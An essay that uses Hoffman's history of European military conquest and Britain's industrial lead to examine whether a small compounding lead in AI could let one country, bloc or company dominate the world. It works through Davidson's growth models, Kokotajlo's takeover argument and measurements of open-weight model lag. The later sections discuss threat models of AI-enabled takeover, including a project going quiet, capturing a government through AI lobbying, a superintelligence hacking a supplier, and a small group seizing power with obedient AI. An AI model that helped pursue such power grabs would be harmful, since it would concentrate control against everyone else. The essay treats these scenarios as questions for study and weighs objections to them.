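Gunpowder weapons should therefore keep improving where rulers fight often, spend heavily, spend mainly on gunpowder rather than older weapons, and can easily adopt one another's innovations. Western Europe met all four conditions from the late Middle Ages onward. China fought foreign enemies in 56 percent of the years from 1500 to 1799, but fought enemies other than nomads in only 3 percent. Mounted archers usually worked better than muskets against nomads. China also taxed lightly. In the 1770s the English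 government collected about 180 grams of silver per person a year, the French 61 and the Chinese about 8.

Japan's warlords improved their guns and tactics quickly during a long civil war, then stopped once the Tokugawa shoguns had unified the country and had nobody left to fight. India is the best evidence that war alone is not enough to produce military innovation. In the eighteenth century it had constant wars and a lively market in weapons, but its rulers struggled to raise taxes, and most of the innovations they used came from Europe.

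### How fast European weapons improved

Hoffman measures progress by comparing the price of weapons with the cost of the labour and materials used to make them. If wages and iron prices are unchanged and gunsmiths compete for customers, a cheaper musket means a gunsmith needs less labour and iron to make one. Across five series of English and French prices between 1382 and 1792, productivity grew by a median of 0.6 percent a year.

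A second method compares the prices of weapons with those of civilian goods made in a similar way. Between the mid-sixteenth and early eighteenth centuries, for example, the price of an English pistol relative to that of a spade fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. This method gives a median productivity growth rate of 1.1 percent a year for weapons, compared with 0.1 percent or less in most of the preindustrial economy.

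Prices do not reflect improvements in how soldiers used their weapons, so Hoffman also estimates firepower. The average French infantryman fired about one successful shot every five minutes in 1600 and two a minute in 1750, a tenfold increase, or 1.5 percent a year. Flintlocks and paper cartridges made loading faster, and bayonets allowed men who had carried pikes to carry guns. The English navy's firepower, relative to the ships and crews it used, grew by 0.4 percent a year between 1588 and 1680.

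| Measure | Growth per year | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 400 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English naval firepower | 0.4 percent | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 4.9 times |
| The edge in the claim | 0.5 percent | 1.65 times | 2.7 times | 7.4 times |
| Weapon prices against input costs | 0.6 percent | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| Weapon prices against civilian goods | 1.1 percent | 3.0 times | 8.9 times | 80 times |
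| French infantry fire | 1.5 percent | 4.4 times | 20 times | 390 times |

Much of the table is extrapolation, since only the French artillery and musket prices cover more than two centuries. The estimates also vary a lot. Compared with input costs, French muskets improved by only 0.1 percent a year, which could be chance. Hoffman thinks the price estimates are too low overall because they leave out improvements in quality and the first years after each invention, when costs fall fastest.

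A lead that grows 0.6 percent a year reaches a ratio of 1.8 after one century. It takes about four centuries to reach tenfold, the ratio used here to represent dominance over one rival. If the European conquests support the claim, they support a version in which dominance takes about four centuries rather than one.

### From faster progress to a lead

Hoffman's figures measure how fast European forces improved, but their edge over other forces was smaller because those forces improved too, partly by copying. In the sixteenth century a Chinese emperor was so impressed by Portuguese cannons that he set up a bureau to make similar ones. Without copying, an edge of 0.6 percent a year would grow into a lead of 11 to 1 after four centuries. If rivals closed 0.5 percent of the gap each year, the lead would be 2.8 to 1, and if they closed 2 percent, it would never exceed 1.35 to 1.

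The Americas came closest to that case, because an ocean had blocked copying for thousands of years. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro's 167 men captured the Inca emperor, who had a bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000. Hoffman credits the victory mainly to swords, lances, horses and discipline. He counts these as part of the gunpowder technology, but most of that advantage was much older than guns. If there is no copying, an advantage that grows by just 0.05 percent a year reaches a factor of about 12 after 5,000 years. Compounding may well explain such a gap, but over far longer than a century.

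### Disease, allies and deference

Disease is the usual rival explanation for the conquest of the Americas. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in late 1520, a few months before Hernán Cortés took the city. Hoffman objects that Asians and Middle Easterners had the same immunity as Europeans, so disease cannot explain why the conquerors came from Europe. It gave the Portuguese no advantage in the Indian Ocean, and in tropical Africa it kept Europeans out. These are good objections, but epidemics could still have made the American conquests much easier. In the 1570s about 150,000 people of Spanish ancestry lived among 8 to 10 million Native Americans, and would have had more trouble ruling a population that had not collapsed. (Hoffman argues that the violence and forced labour of the conquest itself kept that population from recovering.)

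Local allies mattered at least as much. In the final campaign against Tenochtitlan, Cortés had 904 Europeans and about 75,000 Native Americans on his side. Hoffman replies that the allies joined him because his weapons could break the Aztec lines, which they could not do alone. This is plausible, but it means that European technology was decisive only alongside a large local army. Premise 4 held in an extreme form, since many of the invaders' potential opponents fought for them.

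The political scientist J. C. Sharman goes much further in *Myths of military revolution* (2018), calling Europe's military innovations insignificant for its expansion before the Industrial Revolution. European wars involved large, drilled armies, whereas the expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas were tiny. In his view, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and above all by deferring to powerful local rulers. Sarah Kinkel, reviewing Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak* (2019), likewise writes that Europeans could trade in Asia and Africa only with the goodwill of local powers. Europeans did control the sea, but by default, because the land powers of Asia and Africa were largely indifferent to war and trade there, according to the publisher's summary in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*.

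Sharman is probably right about most of Asia and Africa before 1750. Most of the land that Europeans held in 1800 was in Europe, the Americas and Siberia. In Africa, the Portuguese failed to conquer the kingdom of Ndongo. But he understates what ships and forts could do. In 1511 the Portuguese captured Malacca, a major port, although the defenders outnumbered them almost twenty to one. In 1568 they and their allies held their fort there against a besieging force ten times their size.

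India is the hardest case for Sharman, as a review on the military history site StrategyPage points out. The British East India Company took control of Bengal in the 1750s and 1760s, before industrialisation could have given it better weapons. Hoffman's explanation is mostly financial. The Company could draw on British money and naval support, and it outbid Indian rulers for the best officers and their troops. Because it was a company, it also had no succession disputes between heirs. Bengal's taxes then paid for campaigns elsewhere in India, so conquest did fund further conquest. But the Company's initial advantage was much greater than half a percent.

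### The conquests after 1800

After 1800, Europeans gained almost two thirds of the land they controlled outside Europe by 1914. By 1800, weapons were improving much faster than before. Using an index of how deadly each weapon could be in ideal conditions, Hoffman estimates that the effectiveness of an infantryman with a handgun grew by 1.6 percent a year between 1750 and 1903. The effectiveness of field gun crews grew by 4.4 to 5.1 percent a year from 1765 to 1898. Over a century, growth of 1.6 percent a year multiplies effectiveness by 4.9, and growth of 4.4 percent a year multiplies it by 74.

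European states fought one another much less after 1815, but they kept arming, and they could now improve weapons through research as well as war. Industry supplied steamships and railways to carry the weapons, and medicine helped Europeans survive in tropical Africa. Between 1823 and 1836, about 97 percent of British soldiers in West Africa died or had to leave the army. By 1909–1913, the death rate there was below 1 percent a year. In 1893, 700 Europeans with machine guns defeated 5,000 Ndebele warriors in what is now Zimbabwe, although the Ndebele had rifles.

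Europe gained most of its African empire and much of its Asian empire when its military technology was improving several times as fast as the claim assumes. Even then, technology did not always decide the outcome. A Zulu army destroyed a British force at Isandlwana in 1879, and Britain gave up trying to hold Afghanistan.

### Why no European state dominated the others

An advantage that helped Europeans conquer other continents did not give any European state control of Europe, partly because of coalitions and partly because European rulers quickly obtained one another's weapons. The Holy Roman Emperor Charles V banned gunsmiths in Nuremberg from selling firearms to the king of France, but they did so anyway. His son, Philip II of Spain, recruited gunners from Flanders, France and Germany. Two centuries later, France paid the British ironmaster William Wilkinson to help it make better cannons.

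A small, lasting military advantage can make a state formidable overseas even if it is almost useless against neighbours, because distant powers may catch up more slowly. If one state improved its weapons 0.6 percent a year faster than everyone else, and its neighbours closed 5 percent of the gap each year, its lead over them would never exceed 13 percent. Distant powers that closed only 0.5 percent of the gap each year would fall behind by a factor of 2.8 in four centuries.

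Europe's rapid progress also depended on this rough equality, because competition between its rulers gave Europeans their edge over the rest of the world. In Hoffman's model, a ruler who had defeated all the others would have had no reason to keep spending on war, and learning would have stopped, as it did in Tokugawa Japan. A leader whose advantage comes from competition may therefore lose it after defeating its rivals.

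Captured wealth did not break the deadlock either. Spain took huge amounts of silver from its American colonies and spent much of it on European wars, but it could not subdue even the Dutch, who had been its subjects.

### Slow and fast imitation

Copying a European army from the other side of the world took far more than buying its guns. In 1661 Koxinga, a Chinese commander whose father had once worked for the Dutch, besieged the Dutch fort on Taiwan. He could not overcome its crossfire until a German defector showed him how to build European siege works. The Dutch surrendered in 1662. In 1666 Koxinga's heirs failed to take a new Dutch fort, apparently because nobody remembered how to build the siege works. China also had little reason to keep learning European methods, since its own siege methods worked well against Chinese walls and the Europeans on its coast usually preferred trade to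 war.

Hoffman says in Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) that by 1914 "really only China, Japan, and the Ottoman Empire" had escaped European conquest, though Siam and Ethiopia had too. Japan escaped by copying Western methods. American warships forced it to open its ports in 1854, and in 1868 a new government took power in the name of the Meiji emperor. It abolished the feudal domains, introduced a national land tax and conscription, and hired thousands of foreign experts. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. British shipyards built all four of the battleships Japan used at Tsushima, the decisive naval battle against Russia.

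If Japan closed nine tenths of its military gap with the West between 1854 and 1905, it closed about 4.5 percent of the remaining gap each year. At that rate, a leader with a yearly edge of 0.6 percent would never get more than about 14 percent ahead.

Japan had several advantages that other countries lacked. Its government could tax the whole country, many of its people could read, and its leaders had seen from China's fate what might happen to a weak country. Steamships had also made Europe much easier to reach than in Koxinga's time. China bought modern battleships from Germany, but its government raised far less money for its size and left provincial officials to manage much of the fleet. In India, Britain decided how to arm the army and spend the taxes. A leading power can therefore slow imitation by conquering the imitator, but only if its lead is already large enough.

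### Britain's industrial lead

Of all the European states, Britain came closest to the country described in the claim. Maddison estimates that its share of world output rose from 2.9 percent in 1700 to 5.2 percent in 1820 and 9.0 percent in 1870. Its economy therefore grew about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's for 170 years. That advantage was larger than the claim requires and lasted much longer than a century, but Britain still produced less than a tenth of world output at the end of the period.

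The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from about 2 percent in 1750 to 23 percent in 1880. British manufacturing therefore grew about 2.1 percent a year faster than manufacturing in the rest of the world, a fifteenfold relative gain over 130 years. Britain also had the world's strongest navy and its largest empire. Yet in 1864 it could not stop Prussia and Austria from taking Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark, because it had a small army and no continental ally willing to fight.

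Britain lost its industrial lead quickly. By 1900 the United States had 24 percent of world manufacturing and Britain 19 percent. In 1913 the American share was 32 percent, Germany's 15 percent and Britain's 14 percent. Smuggled machines and emigrating workers had long since carried British methods abroad, and both rivals had larger populations to apply them. Britain was still getting richer, but it had no way to stop larger countries from industrialising.

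### How long the dominance lasted

In theory, conquest can amplify a small lead. *Conflict in Unified Growth Theory* (Le Fur and Wasmer, 2023) models two countries that compete for a fixed amount of land. Each country's share depends on its population and military spending relative to the other's. A country with slightly better technology gains some land, which makes it richer and lets it support more people, so it gains more land. It also industrialises first, and the gap widens further.

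Usually, the lead then shrinks. People in the weaker country have more children but educate them less, and the growing population gradually restores the military balance. The weaker country eventually industrialises too, although it remains poorer. But if the leader's initial advantage is too large or comes too early, the weaker country loses so much land that it never recovers, and its population slowly dies out.

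The model leaves out nationalism, distance and third countries, and it assumes that family size is partly a military decision, which is probably unrealistic for most parents. Still, both outcomes have rough parallels in the European empires. In North America, Australia and much of Siberia, settlers came to outnumber the original inhabitants, who never regained control. In most of Asia and Africa, Europeans ruled large populations with few settlers, and their rule ended.

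European colonial rule ended while the economic gap between Europe and its colonies was still very large. Maddison estimates that output per person in 1950 was about 11 times as high in Britain as in India, which had become independent three years earlier. Britain had come out of the Second World War deeply in debt, and many of the Indian soldiers and officials it had relied on to govern India would no longer support its rule. France fought to keep Indochina and Algeria and lost both, although it was far richer than either. Hoffman adds that voters in Europe wanted peace and prosperity more than colonies.

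The European empires stopped growing after the First World War and had almost vanished by the late 1970s. British rule in Bengal lasted about 190 years, but European rule in most of the African interior lasted less than 80. StrategyPage notes that near-total European domination of the world lasted barely a century. Even the settler colonies did not keep Europe in charge, since the United States broke away and eventually outgrew Britain.

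## Whether AI would lengthen or shorten a lead

Britain outgrew the rest of the world for 170 years without coming close to dominating it, because its growth advantage was less than one percentage point a year and other countries could copy its machines. AI might change both conditions. It could make larger economies grow faster than smaller ones, so even a one-off lead of half a percent, harmless under ordinary growth, would widen on its own. It could also speed up progress so much that rivals would not have time to copy the leader's inventions. But AI could also shorten a lead, because when everyone progresses faster, the same stock of secret inventions puts the leader fewer months ahead.

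### Why growth might accelerate

Output has recently doubled about every 30 years, and a limited supply of workers is one thing that keeps it from growing faster. A country that gets richer can build more factories, but it cannot buy more people to work in them, and each additional machine adds less to output when workers are scarce.

AI that could do all work, physical as well as mental, would remove this limit. In his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Tom Davidson describes the resulting loop. Output is reinvested in chips and robots, which serve as labour and produce more output. By itself, this loop would produce fast but steady growth. If an economy of robots reinvests a fixed share of its output and each new robot produces as much as the last, the economy grows by the same percentage each year.

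Growth accelerates if some of the new labour does research. Better technology lets each robot produce more, so reinvesting the same share of output makes the economy expand faster, which supports more research. Growth is then superexponential, meaning that its percentage rate rises over time.

Davidson concedes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly. One common reason is bottlenecks. If AI makes nine tenths of the work in a process instantaneous but the last tenth takes as long as before, the process runs ten times as fast, and no further improvement in AI can make it any faster. Even if AI could do all the work, some bottlenecks would remain, because some steps take time whoever does them, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years.

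The best recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

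Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that this rules out the strongest bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse, which held that additional research labour would achieve little without more computing power for experiments. He still finds it plausible that computing power will become a bottleneck later, and is unsure whether AI research will keep accelerating once AI does all of it. Software research is also among the easiest kinds of work for AI to speed up, so we can infer little about construction or farming from a doubling there.

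### Half a percent in an accelerating economy

To show what acceleration would do to a lead, Davidson uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k sets the pace. At any moment the economy's growth rate equals k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY₀), the runaway point. Physical limits would stop any real economy before then, so the equation can describe only the approach.

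Suppose that two economies start at 1.005 and 1. The leader's size divided by the rival's is then

1.005 × (1 − kt) / (1 − 1.005kt)

This ratio reaches 2 when kt is 0.99, when 99 percent of the time before the smaller economy's runaway point has passed. By then the leader has grown about 200-fold and the smaller economy about 100-fold.

In this model, the percentage lead grows in proportion to the leader's size. A lead of 0.5 percent becomes 1 percent when the leader has doubled in size and 100 percent when it has grown 200-fold. The leader has to grow 1,800-fold to become ten times as large as its rival.

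The clock-time lead, meanwhile, never changes, because the smaller economy follows the same path as the leader after a fixed delay. If the smaller economy starts out growing by 3 percent a year, its runaway point is 33 years away and the leader is two months ahead throughout. The relative lead still grows, because two months of growth multiplies an economy by more as it nears its runaway point. It reaches 2 when the leader is two months from its own runaway point, and 10 when the leader is about a week away.

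| Initial relative lead | Clock-time lead | Leader's growth before it is twice as large | Leader's growth before it is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.005 (half a percent, once) | 2 months | 200-fold | 1,800-fold |
| 1.05 | 19 months | 20-fold | 180-fold |
| 1.16 (half a percent a year for 30 years) | 4.6 years | 6-fold | 56-fold |
| 1.65 (half a percent a year for a century) | 13 years | 1.5-fold | 14-fold |

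(The clock-time leads assume that the smaller economy starts at 3 percent growth.)

The last row is the best case for the claim. A country that had first built a lead of 1.65 through a century of ordinary compounding would need only 14-fold growth to be ten times as large as its rival. A country that starts half a percent ahead needs so much growth that almost anything else, such as a new invention or a bad year, could decide the outcome first.

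The equation also assumes very strong feedback. If the growth rate rose only with the square root of output, a leader that started half a percent ahead would have to grow about 27,500-fold to become twice as large as its rival. And if growth stops accelerating at some maximum rate, the relative lead stops widening too. It settles at

2^(clock-time lead / doubling time)

Davidson writes that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of it. He thinks the ultimate limits of technology might allow doubling in weeks, but he expects physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI can do all work. At that pace, a two-month lead would mean having 12 percent more capital.

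### Trade and foreign suppliers

One of Davidson's objections to his own argument is that the equation treats each country as if it grew from its own resources alone. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so the size of the trading bloc is what matters. If the United States went its own way with 25 percent of world output and everyone else traded with one another, the others would start three times as large. They would pull away, and would be ten times as large as the United States after growing by a factor of only 4.5.

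A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Just over half is enough in theory, but a bloc with 51 percent would have to grow about 220-fold to become ten times as large as the rest.

Davidson thinks that AI could raise the United States' share of world output above half. By his figures, Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar gain would take the United States from 25 percent to about 70 percent. He must mean an eightfold rise in American output relative to the rest of the world's, since eight times 25 percent is more than 100 percent. On Maddison's estimates, however, British output rose only about 3.3 times relative to the rest of the world's between 1700 and 1870. The same gain would take the United States to about 52 percent, and Britain took 170 years to achieve it. China might pass half instead if advanced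 AI required a huge industrial build-up. The easiest way to pass half is through an alliance, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

Trade can help a leader reach half of world output but does less to take it further. If both sides of a trade gain the same amount, the smaller side grows faster in percentage terms. A country with 25 percent of world output that splits the gains from trade evenly with the rest of the world grows three times as fast as the rest, but at 50 percent both grow at the same rate.

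A leader that stopped trading would also lose its suppliers. The most advanced chips, for example, require machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make its own. Davidson replies that a leader might accept this loss. In his example, a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third, so the leader keeps its share of the total, and growth soon makes up for the lost output. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

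This reply works only if growth is already explosive. Recovering from a fall to one third takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year but nearly half a century at the recent pace of growth. The example also assumes that everyone loses the same share of output. Suppose a leader has 60 percent of world output and depends more on foreign suppliers than they depend on it. If its output falls to a third and the rest of the world's falls only by half, the leader will produce no more than the rest of the world combined.

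### Diffusion and the danger of a precedent

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection, and it is the part of the argument he is least sure about. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer a question. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also distil a model if its developer sells access to it, and they can take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy.

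The leader's own companies would spread much of the technology abroad. Davidson gives the example of American AI systems in a German factory. Such systems are most valuable when they have workers, machines and raw materials to direct, and most of those resources are outside the United States. Competing American companies would therefore sell AI services to German manufacturers, whose workers would use them to build new kinds of robots. Those robots would build the next generation, also in Germany.

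The American government could ban such sales to raise the country's share of world output, but a ban would lower American output and might lose the customers to Chinese companies. Davidson doubts that the United States is united enough for this, or that its citizens would want to make other democracies poorer. A small group that seized power with the help of obedient AI might try it. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to extend their existing controls on AI chips to hold back authoritarian countries.

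Davidson's last objection is that excluding others sets a dangerous precedent. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, any 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. After seven rounds only two people would be left. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

He offers several replies. Members might take the risk anyway, as people do when they join a coup. A shared ideology might hold them together, or AI might let them make promises they could not break. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. He finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing.

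The precedent is a bigger problem for an alliance than for a country. In an alliance that produced just over half of the world's output, the United States would account for a little under half of the alliance's total. Its allies would have some reason to fear that it would exclude them next, particularly if it led in AI, and it would have some reason to fear that they would exclude it.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He does not know whether it would make that effort.

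### Resources in space

A country could also get ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all the others combined.

A leader with 60 percent of world output might end up with only 60 percent of the solar system, especially if other countries realised that losing the race for it would leave them powerless. Davidson thinks the first to arrive might be able to take nearly everything, but he doesn't try to settle the question.

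Even if space resources were divided in proportion to each country's output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose accelerating growth has given one country 90 percent of world output. Once it reaches the limits of technology, it stops growing and the others catch up. But if it has claimed 90 percent of the solar system before then, the others together will have only a ninth of its resources, even after copying all its technology. This is the only part of Davidson's argument in which the spread of technology does not eventually close the gap.

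The argument holds only if the country is already far ahead and the others don't try to stop it. A billionfold increase in energy use is about 30 doublings, which would take three decades at one doubling a year. Rivals would have much of that time to launch spacecraft of their own or attack the leader's.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. He puts everyone else's capital at about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of capital could pass that total in nine months if its capital doubled every month. If its capital doubled only once a year, it would need almost nine years, and its monopoly would have to last that long. Davidson calls this outcome unlikely but surprisingly plausible, and later added that it seemed more plausible if AI first improved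 itself far beyond human ability.

### A lead of months

Most of Davidson's argument requires a country or bloc with most of the world's output, but Kokotajlo's 2019 argument required only a lead in time. It started from Paul Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If a 30-year lead would have been enough to take over the world in the industrial era, then a three-year lead should be enough when progress is ten times as fast, and a lead of about four months when it is 100 times as fast.

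Leads of that length are fairly common in technology industries. Kokotajlo therefore put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30 percent or more, even if AI progress was gradual. The leading companies would "go quiet" early on, keeping their discoveries to themselves while using everything that others published. They would not have to sell anything for a few years, because investors or governments would support them. Their secrets would leak only slightly faster than secrets do now, since the spies would still be human.

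Kokotajlo later found that this argument was mistaken about what happens to a lead as progress speeds up. Suppose the leader gains 100 new ideas a year, of which 90 are public and 10 are secret, while a rival gains only the 90 public ones. If the leader has 270 secret ideas, it is three years ahead, because the rival would need three years to gain 270 ideas.

If everything speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 900 public ideas a year, and the leader's 270 secrets put it only 0.3 years ahead. To be three years ahead again, the leader would need 2,700 secrets, which would take another 24 years at its new rate of 100 a year. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration is almost as hard as it would have been to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

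If the leader and its rivals keep all their ideas secret, the lead in clock time stays constant, as in Davidson's equation. It shrinks when most of the leader's progress comes from ideas that everyone can use. This is a serious problem for the original argument, which needed a lead of 0.3 to 3 years to last while progress became 10 to 100 times faster.

When a reader asked whether the ability to take over the world might depend on the number of secret ideas rather than months, Kokotajlo thought that it might. But the argument still fails, because the 270 ideas are worth only three years of progress at the old pace, far short of 30.

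Kokotajlo still thought a takeover was more likely with AI than in earlier periods, and that having about 30 percent of the important research inside one company when the acceleration began would probably be enough. Kokotajlo also pointed out that a company might not need to fight a government if it could gain control of one, for example by using AI to lobby.

### Would copying speed up too?

In a 2025 reply to Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo argued that diffusion would be too slow to matter. If China made progress at 100 times the normal speed, Western engineers would still need about as long as before to reverse-engineer a new Chinese product and build their own version. By then, the product would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems would do the secret work, leaving few human employees to bribe or recruit.

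Kokotajlo therefore thought that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a long enough head start in AI and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He thought a head start of years would definitely be enough, and one of months might be.

Davidson objected that AI would speed up copying as well as inventing. A copier starts with more clues than an inventor, so it should gain at least as much from having AI engineers. The evidence on ordinary products supports this. Mansfield and his colleagues found that people took about 70 percent as long to imitate a product as other people had taken to develop it.

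But this holds only if both sides have equally good AI, and Kokotajlo was imagining a leader with superintelligence and rivals without it. Davidson largely conceded this point. He estimated that in a very fast acceleration, a project six months ahead might have the equivalent of 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. That would be a far larger advantage than the United States has had over China in the past 70 years.

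The disagreement can be stated in terms of d, the fraction of a gap that diffusion closes each year. In Davidson's equation, a small percentage lead widens each year by about the current growth rate times the lead, while diffusion shrinks it by d times the lead, so the lead grows only if the growth rate is higher than d. At 3 percent growth and 2 percent diffusion, diffusion cancels two thirds of the widening. If growth then rises to 100 percent a year and d stays at 2 percent, as Kokotajlo's argument implies, diffusion cancels only 2 percent of the widening. If d rises in the same proportion as growth, to 67 percent, diffusion still cancels two thirds.

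The truth is probably somewhere in between. Newer technologies have spread faster than older ones, so d rises as the world speeds up. Some things also spread much faster than engineers can work. For example, a rival that stole an AI model could immediately use it to copy everything else. But Kokotajlo expects a more advanced AI to be good at stopping such thefts. Factories also take time to build, even for someone who knows exactly how.

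Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about what would happen after the initial burst of software progress. Davidson expected progress to slow eventually, allowing countries such as Germany to get AI about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories then took many years to multiply, Germany would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected robots and factories to start multiplying before software progress slowed, so the leader might already own more than half of the world's useful machinery by the time other countries had good AI.

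Established companies might charge the leader a lot for their knowledge. Davidson said that ASML could demand a large share of the leader's profits, or wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought that a superintelligence could hack ASML, buy it, or hire away its staff and suppliers. Davidson replied that such companies keep their secrets on machines with no internet connection and in their employees' heads, and that starting again with ASML's suppliers would take many months. That delay could erase a six-month lead.

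Neither Kokotajlo nor Davidson has data on a superintelligence, so much of this is guesswork about how capable it would be. Both put the probability that superintelligent AI could design and build something like self-replicating nanotechnology within three months above 5 percent, and Kokotajlo put it below 50 percent. If that happened, diffusion over years would be too slow to matter.

### How far ahead the leaders are now

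The gap between the best AI models and their nearest imitators is easier to measure. Most estimates compare closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them, with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a public closed model scored as well on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

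These figures depend on the day they are measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day because the model did not change.

The lag also depends on the ability one measures:

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open-weight model | 3 months |
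| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

The estimate for cybersecurity in October comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. The other two Epoch figures come from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings on the subject. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested cybersecurity, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed.

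Public tests may make the imitators look better than they are, because developers can train their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

How much such a lag matters depends on how fast AI is improving. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half of the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November 2026 that, by METR's latest estimate, this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a lag of three months is a difference in task length of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8 times. A lag of six to seven months is a difference of 3.2 to 3.8 times, and a tenfold difference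 would take a year.

The three-month figure is, by coincidence, close to the ratio of 1.65 that an edge of half a percent a year produces in a century. But Raschka's lag comes from a general index, the cybersecurity lag from hacking tests, and the doubling time from software tasks. Combining them assumes that open-weight models trail by the same number of months on METR's tasks, which nobody has shown here. Also, a model that can handle tasks 1.8 times as long does not make a country 1.8 times as productive, let alone 1.8 times as strong.

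The doubling time is fairly reliable as a description of the tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. That would put the factor for three months between 1.7 and 1.9. The task lengths were much less certain, and a plausible error could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

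The tests may not reflect ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. If Naam is right, a three-month lead is worth less than a factor of 1.8 in practice.

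For economic output, the same lag would be worth much less unless growth became extremely fast:

| Clock-time lead | Output doubles every 30 years | Every year | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.006 | 1.19 | 2.8 |
| 6.5 months | 1.01 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 year | 1.02 | 2 | 64 |
| 3 years | 1.07 | 8 | over 200,000 |

At the recent pace of growth, a lead of three months is worth about half a percent of output. Even if output doubled every year, the three-month lead would be worth only 19 percent. For that lead to give the leader ten times the follower's output, output would have to double every 27 days.

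So far, the lag does not appear to have shrunk as AI progress has sped up, as Kokotajlo's correction would predict if most ideas were public. On Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Epoch AI estimated the average lag on its general index at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. With so few models, these differences may mean little. But if the lag stays at three or four months while progress gets faster, each month will contain more progress and the leaders' relative lead will grow.

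The leaders may also be further ahead than these figures suggest. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. They also keep many of their methods secret, as Kokotajlo expected. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

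## A simulation of AI leads that feed on themselves

A lead of a few months in AI would be far more dangerous if being ahead helped the leader get further ahead. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) works out when that would happen. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that widens through economic feedback until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. It can start from a gap of any size if the feedback is strong enough, whereas Davidson's argument needs a country or bloc with more than half of world output.

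Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of a leader and a follower over 20 years. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. That result depends mostly on one assumption about whether AI speeds up AI research. In the model, a lead can also grow more slowly through hardware, and American chip controls may be strengthening that effect.

### The three gaps

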